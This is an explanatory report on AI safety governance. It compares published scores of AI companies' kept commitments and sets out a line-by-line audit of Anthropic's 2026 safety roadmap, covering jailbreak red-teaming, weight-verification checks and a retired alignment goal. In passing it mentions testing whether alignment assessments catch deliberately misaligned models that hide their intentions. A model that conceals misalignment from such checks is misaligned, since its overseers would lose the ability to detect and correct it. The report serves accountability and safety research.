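Over those eighteen months, ministers postponed the bill without setting a new date, but they did not withdraw the promise. They had a reason for some of the delay, since one broad law may be better than several narrow ones. But musicians, writers and film-makers were already in dispute with technology companies over copyright, so adding it to the bill meant that safety rules for a few companies would have to wait for a settlement among thousands of people. Bardach would have called this addition "piling on". A minister who wanted the safety rules quickly could have kept them in a short bill.

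The government changed the institute's purpose much more openly. In February 2025 it announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics could object to the narrower remit, but ministers had said what the institute would drop.

The new name is weak evidence that the institute abandoned other kinds of safety work, since in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The delay to the bill probably affected the institute more than the new name did, because without the bill it still needed companies' consent to access unreleased models.

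### Thirty-eight actions out of fifty

Labour has made much faster progress on its other main AI document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the plan for the government, which published it in January 2025. It makes 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. A year later, the government reported that it had met 38 of them.

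That is a rate of 76%, far above the 27% that Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford could confirm in the United States. The two figures are not comparable, because the British government assessed its own work and could count unpublished progress, while the Stanford researchers counted only what they could find. The actions also differ in size. The first recommendation asked the government to set out a long-term plan for computing infrastructure, which officials can finish years before the computers are running.

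One of the 50 recommendations was to keep supporting and expanding the safety institute. None was to pass binding rules for the most powerful models, since Clifford's task was to find ways for Britain to benefit from AI. The government could therefore meet all 50 without fulfilling its manifesto promise. The count is accurate for the plan, but ministers published nothing similar for the promise, which had no list of tasks. If they had added the promise as a fifty-first action, with a responsible minister and a date for the bill, readers of the January 2026 report could have seen whether the bill was late.

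## What published scores say about commitments kept

The British government assessed its own progress on its action plan, while outside researchers and advocacy groups have scored AI companies. OpenAI received 83% in one assessment and 33% in another, mainly because the researchers measured different things.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models by attacking them, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights and report on what their models can do. The White House did not specify what would count as keeping a promise.

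In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave each of the 16 companies a point on an indicator only if they found enough evidence in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

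OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%). Apple, the last company to sign, came last with four (13.3%). The average was 53.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be above 20.8%.

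Some of those zeros mean little, since several signatories barely build models of their own and have few weights to protect. Companies also got some points too easily. Four indicators concern ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make no models for generating either automatically got all four points, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

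### When silence counts as failure

Only one of the eight commitments, covering seven of the 30 indicators, required companies to publish anything. On the other 23, a company could keep its promise and still score zero because it hadn't published evidence. It might have a good reason not to, since describing in detail how it protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that, for each security indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more.

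Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, has kept 24 of the 30 promises and has published good evidence for two-thirds of those. It would score 16 out of 30, or 53%, which is about the average. A company that had kept only 16 promises and documented every one would get the same score. If the researchers give no undeserved points, then

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises with public evidence

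Missing evidence can only lower the result, so the score understates what companies do unless they document everything.

The Stanford researchers who studied US federal agencies avoided this problem by counting unconfirmed tasks separately. With yes-or-no scoring, they would have reported a failure rate of 73% instead of 16%. The 47% of points that AI companies missed likewise combines broken promises with undocumented ones, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done on each part.

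### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories had to publish a framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that later complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, summarises these results by saying that six companies fully complied, four partly complied and six fell short.

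The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B−, to Anthropic, so by its standards even the companies that complied fully had not written very good frameworks. It found their risk thresholds vague and incomplete. These grades depend on one group's judgement, but whether a framework exists is much easier to establish. METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories had published nothing METR counted, ten months after the deadline, which is the clearest evidence of omission in any of the four exercises.

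A published framework may commit a company to very little. In the framework it had at the time of the deadline, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which could excuse it from any protection it found too expensive. A grader who only checks that the documents exist could accept both, while a stricter grader could decide that neither fulfils the commitment.

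### Twelve frameworks against an ideal

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored how much companies promise in twelve of these frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and weighted the results by importance. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

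A company could keep every commitment in its framework and still score 18% in this study, because the framework promised so little. The researchers deliberately compared a young industry's frameworks with practices that older industries had developed over decades.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. Suppose Larkfield scores 80% on testing and 10% on audits, while a rival scores 20% and 60%. If the two criteria count equally, the companies get 45% and 40%, but a framework that used Larkfield's text on testing and the rival's on audits would get 70%. For the twelve real companies, the combined figure is 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, which includes risk committees and audits, where the combined figure is 75% and the median is 20%.

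This suggests that companies could promise far more without inventing anything new. But on 24 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise to pause or to let outsiders audit it, because it doesn't expect the promise to burden it soon. G42, an Emirati company, got 90% for promising annual external audits and finished third overall. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

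### Credit for promises that are not kept

Stelling and colleagues gave more points for "we will" than for "we may consider", since outsiders can't hold a company to the second. That is a sensible way to judge a text, but it can rank companies in the wrong order if they don't do what they promise. A company that promised to stop training within a day of any serious warning sign, and then ignored one, would score higher than a company that promised only to consider stopping and did stop.

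xAI provides a real example. It received 75%, a joint top score, for its framework's provisions on telling the public about risks. Yet Stelling and colleagues themselves mention that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. The card followed in August. A company can also get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, because the researchers checked whether a process existed and not whether it was any good.

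The study's comparison of old and new framework versions bears most directly on goal loss. Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind's earlier definition of a threshold for AI research included the example of doubling the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", so a reader can't tell how much faster progress would have to be. The company also replaced the names of three councils responsible for safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in its revised framework it says only that it may do so.

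Both companies may have kept their old practices and simply written less about them, but without an explanation these changes still count as losses.

### Grades from a panel

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The 37 indicators went beyond documents such as safety frameworks to include tests of the companies' models, lawsuits over harm and the treatment of whistleblowers. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

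Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel with those views might grade every company harshly, but that would not as easily explain why one company does much better in one area than in another.

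Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but, like the Chinese company Z.ai, had not published a safety framework two years later. Mistral told Axios that the scoring method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no framework.

### Meta under different scores

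Meta's position relative to Google shows how much depends on what the researchers measure.

| Source | What the score measures | Meta | Google or Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the 2025 safety framework | 21% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that the company kept its White House promises | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Future of Life Institute | Text of the 2026 safety framework | C− | C |
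| Future of Life Institute | Risk tests the company has carried out | D+ | C+ |
| Future of Life Institute | Benchmark results and recorded harms | D− | C |

Meta scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its 2025 framework, a lead that means little when the scoring depends so much on judgement. Meta described specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and made firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". But Meta was ten points behind on public evidence, and AI Lab Watch, a project that rates wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

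The three grades from the panel are easier to compare, because they come from one exercise with one cut-off date. Google DeepMind's grades for text and conduct are nearly the same, whereas Meta's fall from C− for text to D− for conduct. Part of that fall has little to do with Meta's framework, because the last row includes harm to children on its social platforms, for which a jury ordered it to pay $375 million. A company can cause such harm without breaking any promise about catastrophic risk.

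Whistleblowing offers a closer comparison of policy with practice. The reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it and for suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee who read only the policy could overestimate how safe it was to report a problem.

### How common the losses are

Nobody can average these four sets of results into a rate of goal loss. A company that scores 53% for public evidence has not necessarily broken 47% of its promises, and a framework that scores 18% may have lost no goals since its authors wrote it. The share of White House promises that companies kept could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

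The simple counts are more informative than the scores. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted no framework from six of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. Both companies that revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study made unexplained cuts. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four of the five companies in the index with published frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Some of these changes came with reasons, as Anthropic's did in February 2026, but they show that companies often cut back their published promises, including the companies with the best scores.

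These samples are small and consist mostly of prominent companies that made ambitious promises, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the industry. The exercises are also not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, and all four groups relied heavily on what the companies had published. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three exercises that published a full ranking. They may well be the most careful companies, but a company that was no more careful than its rivals would also tend to rank higher if it published more.

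## How to audit a plan line by line

A line-by-line audit identifies which promises are missing from a particular plan, whereas a score only lets readers compare companies. The auditor splits the strategy into single commitments, then checks whether each one appears in the plan and whether there is evidence that someone has carried it out. Because the auditor judges the organisation against its own stated commitments, the method works on a modest strategy as well as an ambitious one.

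Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good test case. The company introduced this list of dated goals in February 2026, when it dropped firmer commitments. It had logged twelve updates to the list by late October, and it keeps the old goals online.

### Methods from engineers and town planners

Software engineers often have to show that a program built by dozens of people does everything the customer asked for, and they use requirements tracing to do it. Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), defined it as the ability to follow a requirement from its origins to the finished program and back. Engineers usually record the links in a table with a row for each requirement. DO-178C, a widely used standard for aircraft software, calls for such links between requirements, code and tests.

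An engineer traces forwards from requirements to code to find requirements that nobody built, and backwards to find code that nobody asked for, which the tests may have skipped.

Safety strategies are rarely as exact as a software requirement like "the valve closes within two seconds". Town plans can be vague too, and may promise attractive streets or less flooding. Researchers have scored them against lists of features since the 1990s, often with two people scoring each plan separately. Lucie Laurian and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan Implementation* (2004), also checked whether New Zealand councils followed their plans when they granted development permits. A council might have an excellent flood policy and still approve houses without the drains the policy calls for.

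### The procedure

An audit of a safety plan can combine the engineers' links with the planners' separate scorers:

1. Save dated copies of the strategy, the plan and every document that either one relies on.
2. Split the strategy into single commitments. "Block dangerous requests and protect the weights" makes two lines, because a company can do one without the other.
3. For each line, record who will act, what they will do, what they will do it to, on what condition and by what date. Leave a field blank if the text is silent.
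4. Trace forwards from each line to a task in the plan, and from the task to evidence.
5. Trace backwards from each task to a line in the strategy.
6. Code each line as kept, narrowed, substituted, conditioned, postponed or absent. Note separately whether the organisation announced the change and gave a reason.
7. Have a second person code the lines without seeing the first person's codes. Keep a record of the disagreements before settling them.
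8. Send the results to the organisation, and publish its reply along with any corrections.

Saving copies matters even when a company keeps good records. In a May copy of its roadmap, Anthropic gave the deadline for one security project as 15 September in the list of goals and 30 September in the update log. It corrected the error on 29 July. Its archive shows only the right date, so anyone relying on it would not know that the public had seen two deadlines for almost three months.

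The five fields in step 3 make small changes easier to see. The table applies them to Anthropic's goal of making its internal red-teaming as good at finding jailbreaks as its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them.

| Field | Goal set in February 2026 | Result reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Action | Build an internal method for finding jailbreaks | Built an automated system |
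| Object | Filters against chemical and biological weapons | Filters against biological weapons |
| Condition | At least as good as all bounty participants together | Matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons |
| Date | 1 January 2027 | 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic finished almost three months early. The system was tested in 24 comparisons, covering eight bounty questions for each of three generations of filters. It won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months.

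The third row raises a question because chemical weapons appear in the goal but not in the result. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a bounty that covered only biology. The fourth row raises another question, because beating the best submission is not quite the same as beating all the submissions together. If ten people each found a different flaw in a filter, the best submission would represent only one of them. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set, and it plans to publish more detail. An auditor should code the goal as kept and ask the company both questions.

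Backward tracing would also expose the spam and copyright work that Larkfield, the fictional AI company, added to its filter project, because that work doesn't trace back to preventing mass deaths.

Asking for a reply protects the auditor as well as the organisation, as The Next Web learned from its report on OpenAI's Preparedness team.

### Coverage and why lines need weights

The simplest summary of an audit is its coverage:

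coverage = commitments matched ÷ commitments listed

A commitment counts as matched if the plan still contains it in full or the organisation has completed it. A goal due next year can count as matched, because coverage measures what the plan still includes, not how much work is finished. If the auditor can't tell whether a commitment meets either condition, it belongs in a separate count, just as the Stanford researchers counted unconfirmed federal tasks separately from missed ones.

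Suppose Larkfield's strategy has 20 commitments and its plan leaves out only secure storage for model weights. Its coverage is 95%. A rival that leaves out only a promise to publish an annual newsletter also gets 95%, although that omission is far less dangerous.

Weighting the commitments corrects some of this. The auditor gives each commitment a weight based on how much the aim depends on it, then divides the weight of the matched commitments by the weight of all of them. If Larkfield's filter and storage have weights of 10 each and the other 18 commitments have weights of 1 each, the total is 38. Larkfield's coverage falls to 28 ÷ 38, or 74%, and a rival with the same weights would get 97%.

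Even 74% is too high for Larkfield, because the filter does little good once someone has stolen the model. Adding up the weights treats the two safeguards as if each worked independently of the other. An auditor should therefore list next to the percentage every missing commitment that is essential to the aim. Setting the weights before coding starts is also wise, since anyone who knows the codes can choose weights that produce a preferred result.

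### Anthropic's roadmap from February to October 2026

Anthropic's public archive, *Previous goals*, makes this audit possible. For each goal the company has finished, retired or significantly changed, the archive gives the full earlier wording, the target date, the outcome and the reasons for any change. In most cases it also records how confident Anthropic was of success. Without such an archive, auditors have to find changes by comparing texts, as they did with Google DeepMind and xAI.

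The next table traces fourteen commitments, twelve from February and two that Anthropic added in April, to the roadmap as it stood after 19 October. Anthropic calls an ambitious research project on security a "moonshot". Claude's Constitution is the company's published account of how it wants its Claude models to behave.

| Area | Commitment | Position after 19 October | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Match the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October | Kept |
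| Safeguards | Report on data retention by 1 April | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| Safeguards | Within six weeks of the report, set a follow-up goal or announce that there will be none | Announced on 5 May that there would be none | Kept |
| Safeguards | Automate investigations of attacks by 1 January 2027 | Same goal and date | Kept |
| Security | Start one to three moonshots by 1 April | Started two | Kept |
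| Security | Complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 | Same date, with two areas added | Kept |
| Security (April) | Finish the first phase of a highly secure research environment by 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" without physical controls | Postponed, arguably narrowed |
| Security (April) | Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output, by 30 September | Built | Kept |
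| Policy | Publish proposals for policymakers by 1 July | Anthropic considered this done by 8 July | Kept |
| Cross-cutting | Record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records, by 1 January 2027 | Same goal and date | Kept |
| Alignment | Publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of an internal update | The 90 days now run from the use of a model trained on the new text | Conditioned |
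| Alignment | Check a sample of training data against the Constitution | Ran the check, then stopped running it routinely | Absent |
| Alignment | Assess models' alignment partly by examining their internal workings | Continues in practice, but the goal is retired | Narrowed |
| Alignment | Thoroughly attack the company's own arguments that its models are aligned | Did less than it intended, then retired the goal | Absent |

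Nine of the fourteen lines are kept, so coverage is 64%. This figure depends heavily on how the auditor splits and weights the lines. The February roadmap had eight goals, and only the alignment goal was neither kept nor completed, so an auditor who counted whole goals would report 88%. If the auditor weights the five areas in the table equally, coverage is 75%. If the auditor gives alignment half the weight, because they think misaligned models are the main danger, coverage falls to 47%.

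All four figures are based on the same facts. They differ because of the alignment lines, none of which is fully intact. In every other area, Anthropic kept all or most of what it had promised.

Two of the kept lines have uncertain completion dates. Anthropic wrote that it had completed the launch of the moonshots "by April 2nd" and the policy proposals "by July 8th", one day and seven days after their targets. Those are also the dates of its updates, so the work may have been finished on time.

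### A finished report with no goal to follow it

The data retention goal was about how long Anthropic keeps records of what customers do with its models. Many customers have "zero data retention", which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic wanted better principles for deciding who gets this arrangement, and wanted to know how to keep such use safe as models improved.

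The company finished the internal report three days early. In February, it had introduced the goal by writing that it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on" the analysis. The more detailed text below that sentence also allowed it to announce that it was setting no new goals, and it did so. A coder working from the introduction could mark the follow-up as absent, while another working from the details could mark it as kept. The table follows the details because they are more specific, but a second coder is useful for exposing disagreements like this.

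Anthropic explained that it had begun a major project on data retention for some future models. It thought a public deadline would not help because its internal processes would keep the project moving. That may be right, but Anthropic had created the roadmap because it believed public goals help departments cooperate and set priorities, and outsiders can't judge whether internal processes work as well. The archive marks the goal as completed, but there is still no public date for when better principles will govern customers' use.

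### A secure prototype without the doors

The first moonshot was a small trial of AI research under extreme security, including isolated computer networks and matching physical protection. Its first phase was an inventory of what such an environment would need, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it back by four and a half months, announcing the new date and its reasons. It wanted the same people to work on general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

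In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and produced the inventory. It had also started adding some of the controls to its real systems. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

A strict coder could point out that only the first phase had a deadline. On this reading, physical controls belonged to the larger prototype, and Anthropic delivered the inventory by its revised date and then did more than it had to. A broader reading is also fair, because the project was supposed to show how researchers would work under extreme security, and a trial with isolated networks but ordinary physical security can't fully show that. Anthropic's own descriptions also differ slightly. In its update, it claimed to have "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the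 goal, while its archive lists the goal as completed.

Part of the missing work may happen elsewhere. On the same day, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its general list of security improvements, due in July 2027. It did not set a new deadline for the prototype.

The other moonshot went more smoothly. Anthropic built a system that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal an intruder who had secretly altered a model. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic and found one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a web page for the company's testing group, lists a post about progress on the technique, so some public evidence exists beyond the roadmap. Anthropic has since renamed the work "inference verification" because it thinks the old name, "provable inference", suggests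 too narrow a method. Anyone tracing the project by keyword will need to search for both names.

### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic planned to meet its alignment goal by 1 October 2026. It retired the goal on 19 October, and its update treats the goal's parts differently.

Anthropic has kept the public Constitution up to date and says it will continue to do so. In July, however, it changed when the 90-day limit for publishing revisions starts. Suppose Anthropic revised the text on 1 January and first used a model trained on it on 1 June. Under the February wording it would have to publish the revision by 1 April, but under the July wording it would have until 30 August. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it adds a condition to the original promise. The change is partly reasonable, because a text affects nobody until a model trained on it is in use, and the new wording covers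 models that only employees use.

Anthropic stopped the routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. It later repeated the check on another sample and again found nothing. That is a real reason, but a check can also find nothing because it is too weak. Larkfield could test for this by hiding 50 bad examples in its data. A clean result on the rest would be reassuring if the check caught 48 of them, but would mean little if it caught five. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its update.

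Anthropic's shortfall in attacking its own arguments is harder to explain. It had planned to test whether its assessment methods would expose models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. It ran some of these tests and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had expressed high confidence in every part of its alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings), which included these tests. It gives no reason for falling short.

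The company did better on interpretability, where it had been less confident, and reports that interpretability evidence now appears in all its recent system cards. So the assessments continue, and the current policy separately requires alignment evaluations in every Risk Report. An auditor who read only the roadmap would have overstated the loss. The table therefore marks that line "narrowed" rather than "absent".

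Anthropic's general reason for retiring the goal was that it wanted time to consider "which goals are most effective for alignment", and it promised to publish more. That could lead to a better goal. The roadmap names four areas in which the company needs to improve quickly, and for now alignment is the only one without a dated goal. The goal of recording all development work covers some of what alignment requires, since it includes a search for worrying behaviour by AI systems. But monitoring a model closely doesn't necessarily show a company whether its methods would detect a model that hides its intentions.

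The retirement passes the first two tests of a legitimate revision, since Anthropic announced it and gave reasons for most of it. It fails the third for now, because no new measure serves the same purpose as the old ones.

### Goals added in October

An audit that counted only losses would miss additions. On 19 October, Anthropic added platform security to its list of improvements, alongside the physical security of data centres, as it was building more data centres and running more of its own hardware. The archive has no earlier text for the security goal, so seeing exactly what changed requires a saved copy of the page.

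Anthropic also set two policy goals. By 15 December it will publish a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them and how they stay independent. By 15 January 2027 it will either publish a proposal on how policymakers can control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. A coder should record at the start that either outcome meets the second goal, so that an explanation isn't later counted as a broken promise.

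Amodei discussed both subjects in his 30 November essay on AI legislation. Its five principles include evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI with little human help), and control of the overall pace. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Amodei calls the essay "an early outline", so both goals should stay open until Anthropic identifies the documents that meet them.

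### What only tracing finds

A reader who compared the roadmap's goals before and after October would notice that the alignment goal was gone, because Anthropic announced its removal. Further down the same page, the company lists five things it expects to have achieved by the time its AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The wording is identical in the May and October versions, so a program that highlights changed text would not flag the list.

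An auditor who traces each item back to a goal will find one item without a goal. Anthropic introduces the list by writing that it expects to have accomplished "most of the goals listed above". The last item is "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic had retired the goal that covered these measures but still listed them among the things it expected to achieve.

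This may be an editing oversight. Anthropic could also reply that the item is still accurate because it continues to assess its models' alignment. Either way, someone who reads only the list will wrongly think that a dated goal supports the item.

The same exercise also reveals an older mismatch. In this part of the roadmap, Anthropic is still watching for models that could help create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, even though it lowered that threshold in its policy in May 2026. The policy presumably takes priority, but staff who planned from the roadmap would prepare for the wrong threshold.

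### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic said in the roadmap that its AI might reach this point "as soon as early 2027". The list of expectations became relevant before then, because Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met the corresponding policy threshold, for automated research and development.

The disclosure was easy to miss. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, and it removed a line saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so an auditor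 who had saved only the policy and the roadmap would not have known that any duty had begun.

Anthropic had judged in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the declaration, which rested on expected progress, as the policy allows.

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic lists five things it "will" do at this threshold. The table shows the source of each one.

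| Duty at the threshold | Where the details are | Position on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete significant moonshot projects on security | Roadmap | Marked as completed, without the physical controls |
| Record all critical AI development and have AI analyse the records | Roadmap | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Assess alignment systematically, using interpretability and attacks on its own methods | Roadmap, and in part the rules for Risk Reports | Roadmap goal retired on 19 October |
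| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants do | Roadmap | Completed on 6 October, with results for biological weapons filters |
| Publish progress and findings, subject to outside review | Rules for Risk Reports | Next report not yet due |

Four of the five duties therefore lead to roadmap goals. Anthropic confirms the connection in the policy, writing that the roadmap and other sections describe its plans more fully. It adds in a footnote that the list is only an overview and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". But it also describes the roadmap as a set of public goals and "not hard commitments".

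For the third duty, a reader who starts with "we will" in the policy has to go to the roadmap for the details, and finds that Anthropic retired the goal three weeks before it declared the threshold met. The remaining rule requires Risk Reports to include alignment evaluations, but it does not specify interpretability or require the company to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

Anthropic could argue that the list only summarised the roadmap, so narrowing the goal also narrowed the duty. A critic could answer that "we will perform systematic alignment assessments" is an explicit promise, and that a footnote about additional plans doesn't cancel it. The critic's argument is stronger for the assessments themselves, which Anthropic says it still carries out, but weaker for the exact methods, because those came from the goal. Anthropic could remove the doubt by copying the surviving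 measures into the policy.

The board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy requires Anthropic to share the roadmap with both bodies but sets no approval procedure for changing the roadmap. Anthropic can therefore weaken a line of the policy in practice by retiring a roadmap goal, without the board approval it would need to delete the line.

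The date Anthropic crossed the threshold also matters, because it determines whether the company retired its alignment goal before or after the duty that depended on it began. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, when the goal was still active. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. If they were right, Anthropic retired the goal shortly before the duty began.

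Anthropic had expected to finish "most" of the six measures in the roadmap's list of expectations, but by 10 November it had finished three (the moonshots, the red-teaming and the policy proposals). Two more, automated investigations and the recording of development work, were due 52 days later, and the sixth, the alignment goal, was gone. The policy sets no deadline for meeting a duty once the threshold is reached, so the only dates are those in the roadmap, which Anthropic can change.

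The outside review has a different kind of gap, because it is automatically required only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic declared that its rate of progress had met the threshold but did not identify a model that had. Read literally, the rule might not apply to a report that covers only current models. The gap may never matter, since the Trust can request a review anyway and Anthropic has already let METR examine part of its August report. Adding a sentence that ties the review to the declaration would close the gap.

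### An action that no line required

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This may be the most important step the company took after meeting the threshold, but it does not count toward coverage because none of the fourteen commitments in the audit mentions a pause.

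Tracing the pause backward leads only to the policy's statement that Anthropic would consider pausing even when no commitment requires it. The pause is narrower than the promise the company dropped in February, which covered training as well as deployment. Amodei writes in the same essay that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Still, Anthropic held back products when neither its roadmap nor its general duties at the threshold required it to. An auditor should list the pause separately as an action beyond the plan, and note that the published policy and roadmap set no minimum length for it.

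Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. The next report is due by February 2027. Anthropic has described the alignment goal as retired, but has not stated whether it met the goal by 1 October. The report will have to discuss the retirement as a change, and could also clarify whether Anthropic missed the goal.

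## How reliably line-by-line audits find omissions

An auditor who compares a plan with a strategy can miss a dropped promise, or report a promise as dropped when the plan only words it differently. Missing a dropped promise leaves people exposed to a risk they think someone is managing, while a false alarm wastes the organisation's time and makes the auditor's next finding easier to dismiss. Researchers have measured both mistakes in other fields, mainly medicine, and have begun to measure them in AI models that do the checking.

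### What a flag is worth

*Recall* is the share of real losses that an auditor finds. *Precision* is the share of the auditor's flags that are real losses. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, has a strategy with 100 commitments, and its plan has lost 20 of them. Suppose also that the auditor catches 90% of the losses and wrongly flags 10% of the commitments that survive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
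|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Kept | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Recall is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%, but precision is 18 ÷ 26, or 69%. Almost a third of the flags are wrong, although the auditor judged 90 of the 100 lines correctly. The auditor would also report that Larkfield's plan covers 74% of its strategy, when it actually covers 80%.

Precision falls further when losses are rare. If Larkfield had lost only five commitments, the same auditor would raise about 14 flags, and fewer than five would be right. A company that keeps nearly all its commitments can therefore expect most of the flags against it to be false, which is a good reason for auditors to ask it for a reply before they publish.

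### When two coders agree

Auditors can't calculate recall directly in a real audit because nobody has the correct answers, but they can measure whether two coders working separately reach the same result. In urban planning, best practice is to have at least two readers evaluate each plan and to publish a measure of their agreement, according to *Measuring and Reporting Intercoder Reliability in Plan Quality Evaluation Research* (2014).

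The simplest measure, the percentage of lines on which the coders agree, can mislead. Imagine two coders who each flag five lines out of 100 but never the same five. They agree on the 90 lines that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%, yet they haven't agreed on a single loss. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

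Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two coders who each flag 5% of lines at random would, on average, agree on 90.5% of lines (0.05² + 0.95²) and have a kappa of about 0.

The right measure of reliability also depends on how people will use the results. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) distinguishes coders who give the same answers from coders whose answers differ in a consistent way. Two planners may rank twenty towns in the same order even if one always finds half as many good features as the other. That consistency is enough to rank towns, but a line-by-line audit needs coders to give the same answers because each flag is a claim about one promise.

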